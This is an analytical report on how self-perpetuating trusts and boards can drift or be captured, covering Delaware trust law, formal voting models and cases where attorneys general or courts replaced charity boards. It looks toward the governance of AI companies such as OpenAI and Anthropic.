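The simplest way to keep a mandate usable is an amendment clause, which sets out who may change the document and by what vote. The investors' override in Anthropic's 2023 terms was an example. Such a clause can rescue a trust whose purpose has gone out of date, but whoever holds the power to amend can also remove the parts they dislike.

If the founder writes no such clause, Delaware's § 3342 by default allows a trust to be changed in any respect, including its purpose, if the founder and all the serving fiduciaries consent in writing or do not object. Beneficiaries can normally veto a change, but in a purpose trust that veto belongs only to any enforcers. The section applies while the founder is living. After that, §§ 3303 and 3541 stop the court from changing the purpose unless it has become unlawful or the trust no longer serves any purpose. If the founder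 is a company, § 3342 presumably applies for as long as the company exists, which may be indefinitely. If the trustees also elect that company's board, they choose the people who consent on the founder's behalf. The trust document can rule out § 3342, and a founder worried about capture should do so.

Courts have limited power to change a trust's terms. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Latimer Trust* (2013), a cemetery and the trustee of a 1924 trust for burial lots asked the court to modify the trust. They relied on cy pres, the doctrine that lets a court redirect a charitable gift to the nearest workable purpose, and on the court's power to permit departures from a trust's terms. The court refused on every ground. Section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code gives judges more freedom to change a trust's terms in circumstances the founder didn't anticipate, so long as the change furthers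 the trust's purposes. Neither approach helps much when a safety mandate names an obsolete technology but the trust can still serve it, however poorly.

A trust protector, an outsider to whom the trust document gives defined powers, can act faster than a court. Under § 3313, those powers may include removing and appointing trustees, so a protector could have filled the ferry trust's empty seats in an afternoon. But whoever chooses the protector then indirectly controls the trustees, and the document may release the protector from fiduciary duties. Trustees who follow a protector's directions are not liable for the result unless they commit wilful misconduct themselves. By default, they have no duty to warn anyone that they would have decided differently.

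Under § 3343, a protector who can remove and replace a trustee can also appoint additional trustees and give them exclusive control of some powers, unless the trust document forbids it. After 30 days' notice, an inconvenient trustee could therefore lose their vote on the decisions that matter while remaining a trustee. The trustee could still go to court, but the public might see only that the board had grown.

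Trustees may have a less visible way to change the rules for choosing trustees. Delaware lets them merge their trust with a new one and, since July 2026, choose which of the two documents governs afterwards. Morris Nichols describes merger as a way to modify a trust's administrative terms. The main limit in § 3325 is that a merger must not materially change a beneficiary's interest in the money, a limit that has no effect if there are no beneficiaries. Section 3541 would still protect the purpose but might not protect the rules for choosing trustees, although a court could find that trustees who rewrote those rules for their own benefit had breached their duties.

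A time limit eventually ends entrenchment, even if other safeguards fail. Section 409 caps enforcement at 21 years. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *760 ILCS 3/409*, the trust then ends and its property goes where the trust document directs or, failing that, back to the founder if living. The Arizona Legislature's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* allows 90 years. Delaware has abolished the common-law limits, so a trust that holds shares can last indefinitely. A short limit is risky because the people who will receive the shares can wait for the trust to end. The Oregon State Bar (2025) regards the restrictions in § 409 as a problem for trusts that own businesses, and Oregon passed a separate law for such trusts in 2019.

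An Illinois General Assembly bill, *SB0264* (2025), proposed a different model, in which a purpose committee of at least three people and separate enforcers could together change or end the trust by unanimous agreement. No trustee could hold either role. The bill would make capture harder, because an outsider would have to win over two groups, but a single member could block any attempt to change or end the trust.

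### Patagonia's trust and Meta's

At the Patagonia Purpose Trust, the founding family chose the first leaders and still chooses their successors. The trust needs little money, since profits that Patagonia doesn't reinvest go mainly to the environmental nonprofit. It is unclear who could sue to enforce the trust, because Patagonia named no enforcer in its 2022 announcement and does not seem to have published the trust document. A customer who paid extra for a jacket because of the company's values almost certainly has no claim.

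Meta's Oversight Board Trust holds money rather than votes. Meta, then called Facebook, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about which posts to remove, and funded it through a trust so that it would not pay the members directly. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trustees approve the Board's budget and formally appoint its members. They can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for the member's decisions on cases.

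The Oversight Board's charter lets Meta appoint the trustees, apparently including later ones, so the company the Board reviews chooses the people who protect the Board. Delaware's default rule also lets Meta, as founder, sue to enforce the trust. A user whose post was removed probably can't sue, because that user has no more interest in the trust's purpose than billions of others.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, neither Patagonia's trust nor the Oversight Board's relies on its trustees alone to choose their successors. Their trustees are therefore less likely to become entrenched, but both trusts depend on whoever does the choosing. Patagonia's trust could be left unable to appoint trustees if the family quarrelled or died out and the trust document named nobody else to choose them. The Oversight Board's trustees could keep every seat filled and still run out of money, and Meta is the only funder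 they have ever had.

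## Formal models of committees that elect their own members

The simplest model of a self-perpetuating board needs only arithmetic.

### Five seats and three votes

If a five-seat board elects all its members each year by majority vote, a faction of three can re-elect itself and give the other two seats to allies at the next election.

If an election takes four votes, the faction cannot do this, but it can still block everyone else's candidates. Under the holdover rule the sitting members stay in office, so the problem doesn't show until somebody leaves. With four members left, any one of them can block every candidate. With three left, nobody can collect four votes, so the board is frozen and can never fill a seat again without outside help. Founders could instead require the votes of four-fifths of the members in office, but then the faction would control elections once the other two members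 left.

Cumulative voting and staggered terms protect the minority better. Under cumulative voting, each member has five votes and may give them all to one candidate. The two minority members can therefore elect two candidates by giving each five votes, because the faction's fifteen votes can match that total for at most three candidates. Staggered terms only delay the faction, which needs up to five years to take the whole board if one seat comes up each year. If departing members may not vote on their successors, the order in which seats come up also matters, because the remaining members are tied two to two when the first faction member leaves.

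### Drift by bad luck

A board can also lose its mission without a faction, because members misjudge the people they elect. An illustrative model shows how quickly such mistakes add up. It assumes that:

- all five seats change hands at once, which counts as one turnover;
- each newcomer independently has a 10% chance of being off-mission, meaning that once elected they vote against the safety mandate, and nobody can tell beforehand;
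- one or two off-mission members do no harm;
- three or more elect only people like themselves, so the board never recovers.

If each of five newcomers independently has a 10% chance of being off-mission, the chance that one turnover produces at least three off-mission members is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9%. The chance of this happening at least once in twenty turnovers is 1 − (1 − 0.00856)²⁰, or about 16%. If each newcomer's chance of being off-mission is 20%, it rises to about 70%. Twenty turnovers could take twenty years or more than a century, depending on how long members serve. The 10% and 20% are made up, so the exact results matter less than how they change with the assumptions.

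| How the board fills its seats | Chance of losing the mission, 10% error rate | 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five seats, all replaced at once | 16% | 70% |
| Nine seats, all replaced at once | 2% | 33% |
| Five seats, replaced one at a time, with the departing member voting | 33% | 91% |
| The same, but the error rate falls by four-fifths whenever two of the four continuing members are off-mission | 8% | 40% |
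| Five seats, all replaced at once on the advice of one person, who is either sound or recommends only off-mission candidates | 88% | 99% |

Staggered terms make things worse here, because when seats change one at a time, three mistakes in any five consecutive elections are enough, whereas when all the seats change together, the three mistakes have to fall in the same batch. Staggering helps only if the remaining members notice a bad appointment and choose more carefully afterwards, which is the assumption in the fourth row.

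The last row assumes the same error rate per person as the first, but the errors are correlated. A board that finds all its candidates through one search firm, one donor or one circle of friends is closer to the last row than to the first.

Outside appointments work differently because they can undo an off-mission majority. If an outside body fills two of the five seats, an off-mission majority still chooses the other three and keeps control. If the outside body fills three, and each of its appointees has a 10% chance of being off-mission, the majority survives the next turnover only if at least one of the three is off-mission, which happens 27% of the time. In the long run such a board is off-mission about 1% of the time, as long as the outside body itself stays sound.

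### Choosing people like yourself

In the drift model, the sound members all want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, but a board can also move a long way when its members make no mistakes. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) places each member's opinion on a line and assumes that everyone votes for the candidate closer to their own view. In its model of a fixed-size committee, one member at a time comes up for re-election against a challenger, and the other members vote.

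Suppose the five members of a board hold positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a tied vote goes to the challenger. The member at 1 faces a challenger at 6. The members at 2 and 3 prefer the incumbent and those at 4 and 5 prefer the challenger, so the challenger wins and the board now holds positions 2 to 6. The member at 2 then faces a challenger at 7, and so on. After a hundred such votes the board holds positions 101 to 105, although no member ever changed their mind or voted for the more distant candidate.

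Alon and colleagues prove that this can happen to any committee whose members all differ, under what they call the standard majority rule. Requiring one extra vote limits the drift. In the example, if a challenger needs three of the four votes, the middle member can never get beyond 13. On a board with an odd number of seats, their standard rule lets a challenger win with the votes of half the other members, so a five-seat board on which ties favour the incumbent already requires the extra vote.

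These are worst cases, in which someone hostile picks both the member who comes up for re-election and the challenger. On a real board, a chief executive or a search firm that draws up the shortlist might have that power, so the result is mainly a reason to be careful about who controls nominations.

Higher thresholds limit drift further but can entrench a member. Alon and colleagues show that on a large committee, once replacement needs more than about three-quarters of the votes, some arrangements of opinion make one member irremovable. On an eleven-seat board, this can happen when replacement needs nine of the other ten votes. If five members are far to one side, five are far to the other, and one is in the middle, any challenger who suits one camp better than the middle member suits the other camp worse, so no challenger gets nine votes. The middle member stays as a compromise, whether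 or not they are good at the job.

In another version of the model, the group keeps growing, and two random candidates appear at each step. If admission must be unanimous, the group admits only people increasingly close to the extremes, because all members prefer the same candidate only when both candidates stand near the same end. A founder's veto can also backfire. Suppose the founder stands at one end of the line, and a candidate can join only by being the closer of the two to the founder and winning the votes of more than half the group. Whatever its starting membership, the group eventually admits only people near the opposite end. The members furthest from the founder accept the founder's preferred candidate only when the other candidate is even further from the founder than they are, so most new members come from pairs that the founder would have liked to reject.

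*Convergence of the Quantile Admission Process with Veto Power* (2018) relates the veto model to professional standards, where a supervising committee holds the veto. The result applies only loosely to a regulator or founder who can reject trustees but not nominate them, because boards rarely grow without limit.

### Giving up control for a good candidate

A majority may also knowingly allow itself to lose control. *Corporate Board Dynamics* (Schmeiser, 2009) models a company board whose directors choose their own successors, as they mostly do in practice. Outsiders want the board to monitor management, while insiders, who have financial ties to management, may gain more if the board does not. In each period, the board chooses by majority vote between one inside and one outside candidate, whose quality varies, and a randomly chosen director retires.

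If insiders on a three-seat board gain enough from lax monitoring, two of them keep control permanently, because they always elect another insider. On a board with one insider and two outsiders, the outsiders elect a second insider if the candidate is attractive enough, even though they know there is a two-thirds chance that an outsider will retire and leave insiders in control. The outsiders do this more readily than shareholders would want, because they will have retired before most of the harm is done. If they do it every time, the board eventually consists entirely of insiders.

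The same thing could happen to a guardian body if its best-qualified candidates were the company's former executives or investors, even though each appointment might be sensible by itself.

Schmeiser also simulated a fifteen-seat board. With seven insiders already on it, outsiders were very reluctant to elect an eighth. But a board that started with an insider majority very probably still had one after twenty periods. He compared two stock exchange rules from 2003, one requiring a majority of outside directors and the other a nominating committee of outsiders. The committee rule did better for shareholders in the simulation. It allowed an insider majority but let the outsiders choose new directors, so the board usually returned to outside control. The rule made little difference when the model assumed that insiders had little to gain from lax monitoring.

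### Voting with the next vote in mind

Members who look ahead may vote for people they dislike or refuse to vote for people they like. *Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 1998) models a society that lasts for a known number of periods, where nobody ever leaves and a single member's vote is enough to admit a candidate. Members want to spend time with friends and avoid enemies.

In one example, a founder has five friends, each of whom has one friend whom the founder dislikes. If the founder admits only the five at the start, they admit their own friends in the second of four periods. The founder can delay this by also admitting one particular enemy at the start. With that enemy on the committee, the five's friends would no longer have any reason to keep out another candidate, whom the five dislike, so the five wait until the last period to admit anyone. If each friend adds one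 point per period and each enemy subtracts about one, the founder scores about 11 by admitting the enemy and about 4 by admitting only the five.

Few boards admit people on a single member's vote, but the example shows why votes on appointments are poor evidence of what members want. Barberà and colleagues also describe a case where such tactics are unnecessary because a friend's friend is always a friend. Founders can then safely admit everyone they like immediately. For a guardian body, this would mean that people who share the founders' view of the mission also choose successors who share it.

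*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts 2015, a revision of a 1999 paper) models clubs that vote on their own size. Members join in order of seniority, and junior members gain more from a larger club. Roberts proves that the club always does what its median member wants, given how that member expects later votes to go. The club's size never cycles and settles in finite time.

A club may settle at a size that its median member dislikes. In a version of Roberts's example, the median member of a thirteen-person club would prefer twelve. But the median member of a twelve-person club would cut it to ten, which the first club's median member likes much less. So the club stays at thirteen, unless its members care very little about the future. By the same reasoning, a board might leave a seat empty even though every member thinks it should be filled, because each worries about how the newcomer will vote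 later.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin extended this reasoning to constitutions and coalitions in a 2012 paper, which Roberts cites as building on his results. In their model, an arrangement can last because the alternatives with enough support to replace it are themselves unstable. People may therefore resist an improvement because of the further changes it would make possible.

Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2019), in *Deadlock on the Board*, show how a board can freeze even when all its members agree on what would be better today. Each of their directors favours a different type of chief executive. A director may vote to keep a bad one because a good one would be hard to replace when that director's own favourite becomes available. On a board without a majority of one type, this happens when

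*pb* ≥ 1/*δ* + (*v*₀ + *v*₁)/2

where *p* is the chance that a director's favourite type becomes available, *b* is the extra benefit the director gets from that type, *δ* is the weight on the future, and *v*₀ and *v*₁ are the quality, from 0 to 1, of the current chief executive and the alternative. With *p* = 0.3, *δ* = 2 and qualities of 0.2 and 0.6, *b* must be at least 3. Deadlock of this kind therefore requires strong biases. It becomes more likely the longer directors expect to stay, which is an argument for short terms.

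Donaldson and colleagues also find that directors with some power to choose new colleagues are less likely to block good decisions, because they expect to get their way later without blocking them. If directors have all the power, as on a self-perpetuating board, their biases dominate. Outside appointments may therefore make deadlock more likely even though they make capture less likely. Sharing the power of appointment may work better than giving it all to either side.

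### What the models leave out

Money barely appears in these models. Insiders in Schmeiser's model receive a fixed private benefit, but no investor offers a director a job or threatens to withhold capital. Adding money to the drift model would raise the error rate, and the errors would no longer be independent, because one rich investor can influence several members at once.

Most of the models also assume that members know what candidates want. Barberà and colleagues, for example, assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Real candidates can hide their views, or change them after a few years of working closely with a company's managers.

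The model also leaves out reputation, so good candidates are always available, however badly the board has behaved. In reality, they may refuse to join a discredited board, which would raise the error rate just when the board most needs sound members. But public criticism could also lower the error rate by making members more careful.

For AI companies, the most serious omission from these models may be resignation under pressure. Barberà and colleagues exclude resignation and acknowledge that this rules out threats to resign. Schmeiser's directors retire at random, and in the fixed-size committees of Alon and colleagues a member leaves only after losing a vote. In all these models, a majority that votes together keeps its seats, but the majority on OpenAI's board in November 2023 did not.

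## When attorneys general and courts have replaced boards

A judge or regulator can also remove a board majority that votes together. This has happened at several large American charities, and five of the cases are well documented: the Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania, the Bishop Estate in Hawaii, Adelphi University in New York, Sweet Briar College in Virginia and the Pacifica radio network in California.

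### Who can go to court, and for what

The attorney general's power to act for the public comes from an old doctrine called parens patriae. Statutes specify some details, but the duty remains loosely defined. The PA Elder, Estate & Fiduciary Law Blog (2007) argued that Pennsylvania's legislature should clarify what the "public's interest" in a charity covers, because lawyers had to look to a court opinion for the answer.

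An attorney general usually begins by investigating, demanding minutes, accounts and contracts. The attorney general can then sue and ask a judge to stop a transaction, remove trustees or make them repay money. The most drastic remedy is to dissolve the charity and transfer its assets to another one. Judges are reluctant to do this. New York's attorney general asked a court to dissolve the National Rifle Association in 2020, but the judge threw out that part of the case in 2022.

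Many investigations end in a settlement in which the board accepts new rules or some members agree to leave, often without admitting wrongdoing. In Pennsylvania, trustees also submit their accounts to the Orphans' Court, which handles trusts and estates. The attorney general can object to the accounts, so trustees who need a judge to confirm them have a reason to settle.

People other than the attorney general and fellow board members can sometimes sue. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the founder of a charitable trust can sue to enforce it, and some courts have heard suits by donors who attached conditions to a gift. Some courts also accept a person with a "special interest", meaning a stake in the charity that differs in kind from the general public's. This test is hard to pass, as former pupils of the Hershey school found. An attorney general may also let private people, known as relators,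 sue in the state's name, as one group of Pacifica's listeners did.

### The Hershey Trust

Milton Hershey, who founded the chocolate company, gave most of his fortune to a trust for a school for orphans. The Hershey Trust Company manages the money. In 2002 the same people sat on its board and the school's, and they elected their own successors, according to the trial court ruling attached to the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002).

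On July 25, 2002, the trust announced that it had told Hershey Foods to look for a buyer. The trustees wanted to spread the risk, because the school's $5.9 billion depended heavily on the company's shares. But the town of Hershey also depended on the company, and local officials and employees protested. On August 19, at the request of the attorney general, Mike Fisher, the Orphans' Court ordered the trustees to explain why they should not disclose how the sale was going. Four days later Fisher asked the court to halt the sale. The trust's lawyer replied that the attorney general had no authority to seek such an injunction, according to the Herald-Standard's *Judge issues temporary restraining order against Hershey sale*.

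Judge Warren Morgan blocked the sale. Most legal experts following the case expected the trust to win its appeal, according to a New York Times report summarised in Convenience Store News' *Hershey Injunction Contested*, but the appeal court upheld the injunction. The trustees then settled and gave up the sale, turning down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. The fight lasted about eight weeks.

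In October, with no sale left to block, Morgan lifted the injunction and ordered the trust to notify the attorney general promptly if it again planned to sell the controlling stake. He also wrote that the board members were "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve" and called for an unspecified "reconstituting" of the trust, Convenience Store News reported in *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*. Most of the members had left by the end of the year, but enough stayed to keep the trust running without an interim board.

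The former pupils had complained about the board years before the attempted sale. Quimbee's case summary *In re Milton Hershey School Trust* recounts that their association told the attorney general the managers were departing from the founder's purpose. The attorney general investigated and negotiated a reform agreement. After the board changed, the managers argued that they no longer needed the reforms, and the attorney general agreed to modify the deal. The association sued to restore the original terms, but the trial court dismissed the suit for lack of standing. In 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court agreed that the association had no special interest that would let it sue. An attorney general can therefore give up reforms that a board has promised, and the people who asked for them may be unable to challenge the change in court.

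In 2013 a new attorney general, Kathleen Kane, ended a two-year review with another agreement, which required a range of new practices although her office had found insufficient evidence of any breach of duty. In 2016 two investigations cleared the trustees of violating their conflict-of-interest policy, but Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* reports that a new agreement required half of them to leave by the end of 2017 and limited service to ten years. It also set directors' pay at $110,000 a year. The board was also growing from 10 seats to 13 and one trustee had just resigned, so Fortune (2016) counted nine openings.

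A new rule in the agreement requires the Hershey Trust Company's board to send the attorney general's office a candidate's résumé and an account of any relationship with sitting members at least 30 days before the election, according to FOX43's *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016). The office has time to object but cannot veto the candidate, so the board still elected its own successors after three agreements in fourteen years.

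### The Bishop Estate

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop left her lands in a trust, known as the Bishop Estate, to support the Kamehameha Schools. Her will gave the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court the power to appoint the trustees, and they did so for more than a century. By the 1990s each trustee earned about $1 million a year, and the five trustees included a former speaker of the state House and a former president of the state Senate.

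*Bishop trustees are masters of delay*, a May 1999 column in the *Honolulu Star-Bulletin*, reports that rumours spread in 1994 that the justices wanted to appoint Governor John Waihee, who had appointed all of them, as a trustee. According to the column, they created an expert panel to make the choice look clean, but the panel voted him off its list. Having outsiders choose board members does little to prevent capture if those outsiders owe favours.

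In August 1997 five prominent citizens attacked the Bishop Estate's trustees and how they were chosen in a newspaper article called "Broken Trust". Hawaii's attorney general, Margery Bronster, investigated and in 1998 asked the probate court to remove all five trustees. She accused them of mingling their own interests with those of the schools, draining assets, mismanaging the schools and obstructing her investigation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Unusual Move, Hawaii Seeks to Remove Trustees of Embattled Bishop Estate* (1998).

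A federal tax audit moved the case faster than these charges did. In February 1999 Judge Kevin Chang ruled that all five trustees had conflicts of interest in the audit because the auditors were questioning their pay. He decided to give the audit to special administrators but left the trustees in charge of everything else, the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) reported. On May 6 another judge permanently removed one trustee, Lokelani Lindsey, in a suit brought by two fellow trustees. The next day Chang temporarily removed her and three others, and accepted the resignation of the fifth, Oswald Stender.

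Chang named interim trustees the same day. They said they did not want permanent seats and would stay out of choosing future trustees, but by September they had proposed a selection plan. Chang's order gave them and the attorney general 90 days to seek the old trustees' permanent removal. In August another judge barred two of the old trustees until at least March 2000, and by the end of 1999 all five had permanently lost their seats.

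The court also had to decide who would appoint the next trustees. The attorney general proposed that the judges of the state's intermediate appeals court do it. Randy Roth, a law professor who had co-written "Broken Trust", told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin that this would move the problem to a lower court. The Hawaii Probate Court's *Order Granting Petition for the Establishment of a Procedure* (2000) called the proposal illogical and gave the appointing power to the probate court itself. It reasoned that the will's method of appointment could no longer be used and that the princess had accepted the probate court's ultimate authority over her trust.

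The bigger change was probably that a committee now helps to select candidates, since it isn't obvious why a probate judge would resist political pressure better than an appeals judge. This arrangement has lasted, and the court approved an updated version in 2025.

### Adelphi University

The Regents, who oversee education in New York, have the unusual power to remove a university's trustees after holding their own hearing, without going to a judge. The state's Education Law lets them do this for misconduct, incapacity or neglect of duty, or because the institution has failed to carry out its educational purpose.

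Adelphi is a private university on Long Island whose trustees elected their own successors. Peter Diamandopoulos became its president in 1985. Over the next decade full-time undergraduate numbers fell from 4,600 to 2,600, while his pay rose far above that of comparable presidents. His benefits included a Manhattan apartment, which he defended as the university's "New York base", according to Times Higher Education's *Adelphi chief packs his bags*. In 1995 professors, students and former trustees formed a coalition against him. They would ordinarily have had trouble getting standing to sue, but in April 1996 opponents petitioned New York's Board of Regents directly.

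The trustees twice asked the courts to stop the hearing, partly because someone other than the Regents had started the case, and both attempts failed. In February 1997 the Regents voted, with one dissent, to remove 18 of the 19 trustees. They found that two trustees had benefited personally from dealings with the university. The old board won a court order blocking its removal, but a higher court soon reversed it.

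The Regents installed a new board, which dismissed the president, Diamandopoulos, at its first meeting. The bylaws would have made the provost his successor, but Diamandopoulos had appointed the provost, and the new trustees thought the two were too close. They set up a committee to find an interim president instead, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Adelphi trustees fire president* (1997). A captured board's influence can thus extend to who is next in line when its president is removed. The Regents seem to have replaced the trustees without changing how trustees are elected.

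### Sweet Briar College

In March 2015 the board of Sweet Briar, a private women's college, announced that the college would close after the summer because it was running out of money. The board elected its own members. Nobody accused the directors of enriching themselves, but alumnae disagreed with the decision and raised funds to fight it.

The memorandum of understanding that ended the dispute lists three suits against the college. The county attorney, Ellen Bowyer, brought one in the state's name, and private individuals brought the other two. Virginia's attorney general, Mark Herring, at first disputed Bowyer's authority to sue on the state's behalf but later convened a mediation with everyone involved. In early June the state's Supreme Court sent the litigation back to the county court. The parties reached a deal on June 20, and a judge approved it two days later.

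Sweet Briar College's president and at least 13 directors agreed to step down. In return, the alumnae's organisation promised $12 million within 60 days, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Alumnae Declare Victory in Fight to Save Sweet Briar*. The attorney general agreed to lift restrictions on $16 million of the endowment so that the new board could spend it on running the college. The new directors took over without an interim board, and the conditions they accepted were more about money than elections.

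No court ever decided whether the old directors had done anything wrong. Their view of the finances may have been reasonable, if pessimistic, although the college was still open a decade later. The alumnae gained control of the board because they had money, a lawsuit in progress and an official willing to mediate.

### The Pacifica Foundation

Pacifica owns five noncommercial radio stations with left-wing audiences. Each station had a local advisory board, and these boards sent members to the national board until 1999, when the national board began choosing its own members. Listeners, advisory board members and dissident directors sued.

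In July 2001, while the cases were pending, the parties signed a *Stipulation* (2001) that barred Pacifica from adding or removing directors, or amending its bylaws, without 30 days' notice to the plaintiffs. The only exception was for directors who chose to resign. Without the notice requirement, the majority could have changed the board's membership before a judge ruled on it.

The board gave in that December. According to Democracy Now!'s *Whose Station?*, Pacifica was close to bankruptcy and pressure from listeners had driven several directors to resign. That account is partisan, since the dispute had driven the programme off Pacifica's stations. The *Settlement Agreement* created an interim board to run the network, rewrite the bylaws and hold elections. The old majority, the dissident directors and the local advisory boards each named five members. The interim board had 15 months, which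 only a judge could extend. Two-thirds of its members could apply for an extension, as could a "balanced majority" with at least one person from each group, or three of the five advisory boards.

Two of the interim board's three equal groups had opposed the old majority, so the board was less neutral than it looked. *Pacifica settles suits with transfer of power* (Janssen, 2001) predicted that progressive activists would probably win control. At its first meeting, on December 29, the board passed three resolutions by 9 votes to 6 or 9 to 5. According to a letter in which nine members asked the judge to uphold the resolutions, none of the old majority's five appointees voted for any of them. An interim board made up of the opposing parties continues their fight, though at least in this case a judge reviewed the divided votes.

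Pacifica's interim board was still working on the bylaws in 2003, after its original 15 months had run out. Under the new bylaws, each station has an elected board that chooses four national directors, and affiliated stations choose two more. Listeners can remove local board members, and board members can unseat one another. Supporters hoped the new rules would end years of infighting, according to Current, a trade newspaper for public broadcasting, but the infighting continued. In 2021 Pacifica went to court to stop another group from replacing the bylaws, and the case took four years to settle. Elections had ended the board's entrenchment, but they also gave every faction a permanent reason to fight over the rules.

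### The US Institute of Peace

Congress created the Institute of Peace in 1984 as a nonprofit corporation to promote peaceful solutions to conflicts abroad. The president appoints most of its directors, with the Senate's consent, and the statute limits his power to remove them. In March 2025 the Trump administration dismissed directors anyway and installed Kenneth Jackson, an official at the foreign aid agency USAID, as the institute's acting president. The institute sued.

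On May 19 Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) declared the removals of the institute's directors unlawful and "null, void, and without legal effect". On June 27 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended her ruling while the government appealed. It reasoned that the institute exercises substantial executive power and counts as part of the government, whatever its corporate form. It concluded that the limits on removing the directors were therefore probably unconstitutional. In November the court refused to lift part of that suspension.

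The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a case about the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the justices ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing that agency's commissioners at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling expressly overturned a 1935 precedent. By September the institute was back in court to stop the administration from carving Trump's name into its headquarters. The appeals court blocked the carving but left the takeover in place, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *The Court Blocked the Carving* (2026), a machine-written comparison of press reports.

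In the five charity cases, officials had to convince a judge, a panel or the board itself before anyone lost a seat, and the old members mostly stayed in charge until then. At the institute, the administration replaced the board first, and its appointees have run the institute during the litigation. It relied on the president's constitutional power over the executive branch, so the case does not let a president dismiss the directors of a private charity. But it does show a risk in having a president appoint a guardian body's members so that they cannot re-elect one another. If Congress sets up such a body, a clause protecting its members from dismissal may do little to keep them in office.

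### What gets officials to act

| Case | Who chose the board | What set off the intervention | Time until the board changed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey, 2002 | The board itself | Attempted sale of the central asset | About four months from the announcement | Injunction, then settlement |
| Hershey, 2016 | The board itself | Questions about conflicts of interest and pay | Departures continued until the end of 2017 | Settlement |
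| Bishop Estate | Supreme Court justices | Self-dealing and a tax audit | 21 months from "Broken Trust" | Court orders and resignations |
| Adelphi | The board itself | The president's pay and trustees' business dealings | Under ten months from the petition | Regents' order after a hearing |
| Sweet Briar | The board itself | Planned closure | Under four months from the announcement | Settlement |
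| Pacifica | The board itself, from 1999 | The board's takeover of its own elections | Nearly three years | Settlement |

A sale or a closure gets a quick response because it has a deadline. Opponents need only persuade a judge to delay it, and a board that cannot complete its plan has much less reason to hold out. Cases of self-dealing take longer because somebody has to obtain the records and prove the wrongdoing. The Pacifica case took longest, perhaps because the board had changed its own bylaws, which boards are normally allowed to do, and was not selling anything or obviously stealing.

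Settlements brought about most of these changes. Adelphi was the only one of the five charities where a whole board lost its seats after a full hearing. At the Bishop Estate, only Lindsey lost her seat after a trial, and temporary orders removed the other trustees before anyone had proved the main charges against them. Directors settle for reasons that have little to do with who would win: legal bills, personal liability, bad publicity and, at Pacifica, the prospect of bankruptcy. So an attorney general may be able to change a board with a mediocre case, but may need years even with a good one if the directors are stubborn and well funded.

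### Has anyone removed a board for neglect alone?

None of these boards lost its seats merely for neglecting its mission. Adelphi's came closest, since only two of the 18 trustees whom the Regents removed had benefited personally. The Regents removed the other 16 essentially for failing to supervise the president's pay, but that failure left contracts, dates and sums of money that a panel could examine.

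The Hershey Trust is a better test, because the former pupils' complaint was about the trust's purpose. It led to an agreement on reforms, which the attorney general later loosened, and no trustee was forced out. The two-year review that ended in 2013 also changed practices without replacing any trustees. Judge Morgan's phrase "distant and disconnected" describes neglect, but he wrote it after the board had tried to sell the company. Without the attempted sale, there would have been no injunction and almost certainly no opinion.

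When a board does too little, a judge has no transaction to stop and no obvious date for the breach. Courts also give trustees wide latitude in how they pursue a purpose. The people best placed to notice the failure, such as staff or former pupils, mostly have no standing to sue. If a guardian body spent ten minutes discussing each AI model its company wanted to release and approved every one, an attorney general might well respond as Pennsylvania's did, with an agreement about procedures.

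### When the enforcer is running for office

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reached agreements with OpenAI in 2025, are elected politicians. Critics worry that elected attorneys general will use charities to win votes, and the first Hershey case supports this worry. Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, was running for governor in 2002. The proposed sale of Hershey was unpopular with voters around the town, and Progressive Grocer's *Judge Hears Hershey Sale Opponents Today* reported that people were questioning his sincerity.

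Fisher's argument was also political. The trust exists for the children at the school, but he told the court that a sale would irreparably harm the company's home town. Two weeks before he asked for the injunction, he had announced a bill to make trustees consider the community before selling a controlling stake. If it took a new law to require that, the Hershey trustees had arguably been meeting their existing legal duties.

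Cancelling the sale of Hershey probably cost the children money. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, found that Hershey's shares rose by about 25% on news of the sale, after adjusting for market movements, and fell by about 12% when the trustees cancelled it. They put the cost to the trust at roughly $850 million. The endowment still grew to about $12 billion by 2016, so the losses the trustees had feared from relying on one company had not happened, though that may have been luck. Hershey still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, and Sitkoff told Fortune that the children were bearing a risk that the trust could have avoided without lowering its expected return.

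But to block the sale, Fisher had to persuade Morgan and then an appeal court that experts expected to rule against him. The attorney general's office can also act without the attorney general. Kathleen Kane's office announced the 2016 agreement without her because she was under indictment for leaking grand jury information and could not practise law.

Appointing attorneys general instead of electing them doesn't solve the problem. Hawaii's governor appoints the attorney general, subject to the state Senate's approval. In the spring of 1999, days before Judge Chang removed the Bishop Estate's trustees, the Senate refused Attorney General Margery Bronster a second term. The *Star-Bulletin* column blamed her fight with the trustees. Richard Wong, the trustees' chairman, had been president of the Senate until 1992.

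## How OpenAI's board was replaced in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. By the following Tuesday night the directors had agreed to take him back, and most of them had agreed to leave. Nobody outside the boardroom could vote them out, and no judge or attorney general had ordered them to go. At each of the charities, by contrast, someone with legal power over the board had gone to court or opened a hearing before its members left.

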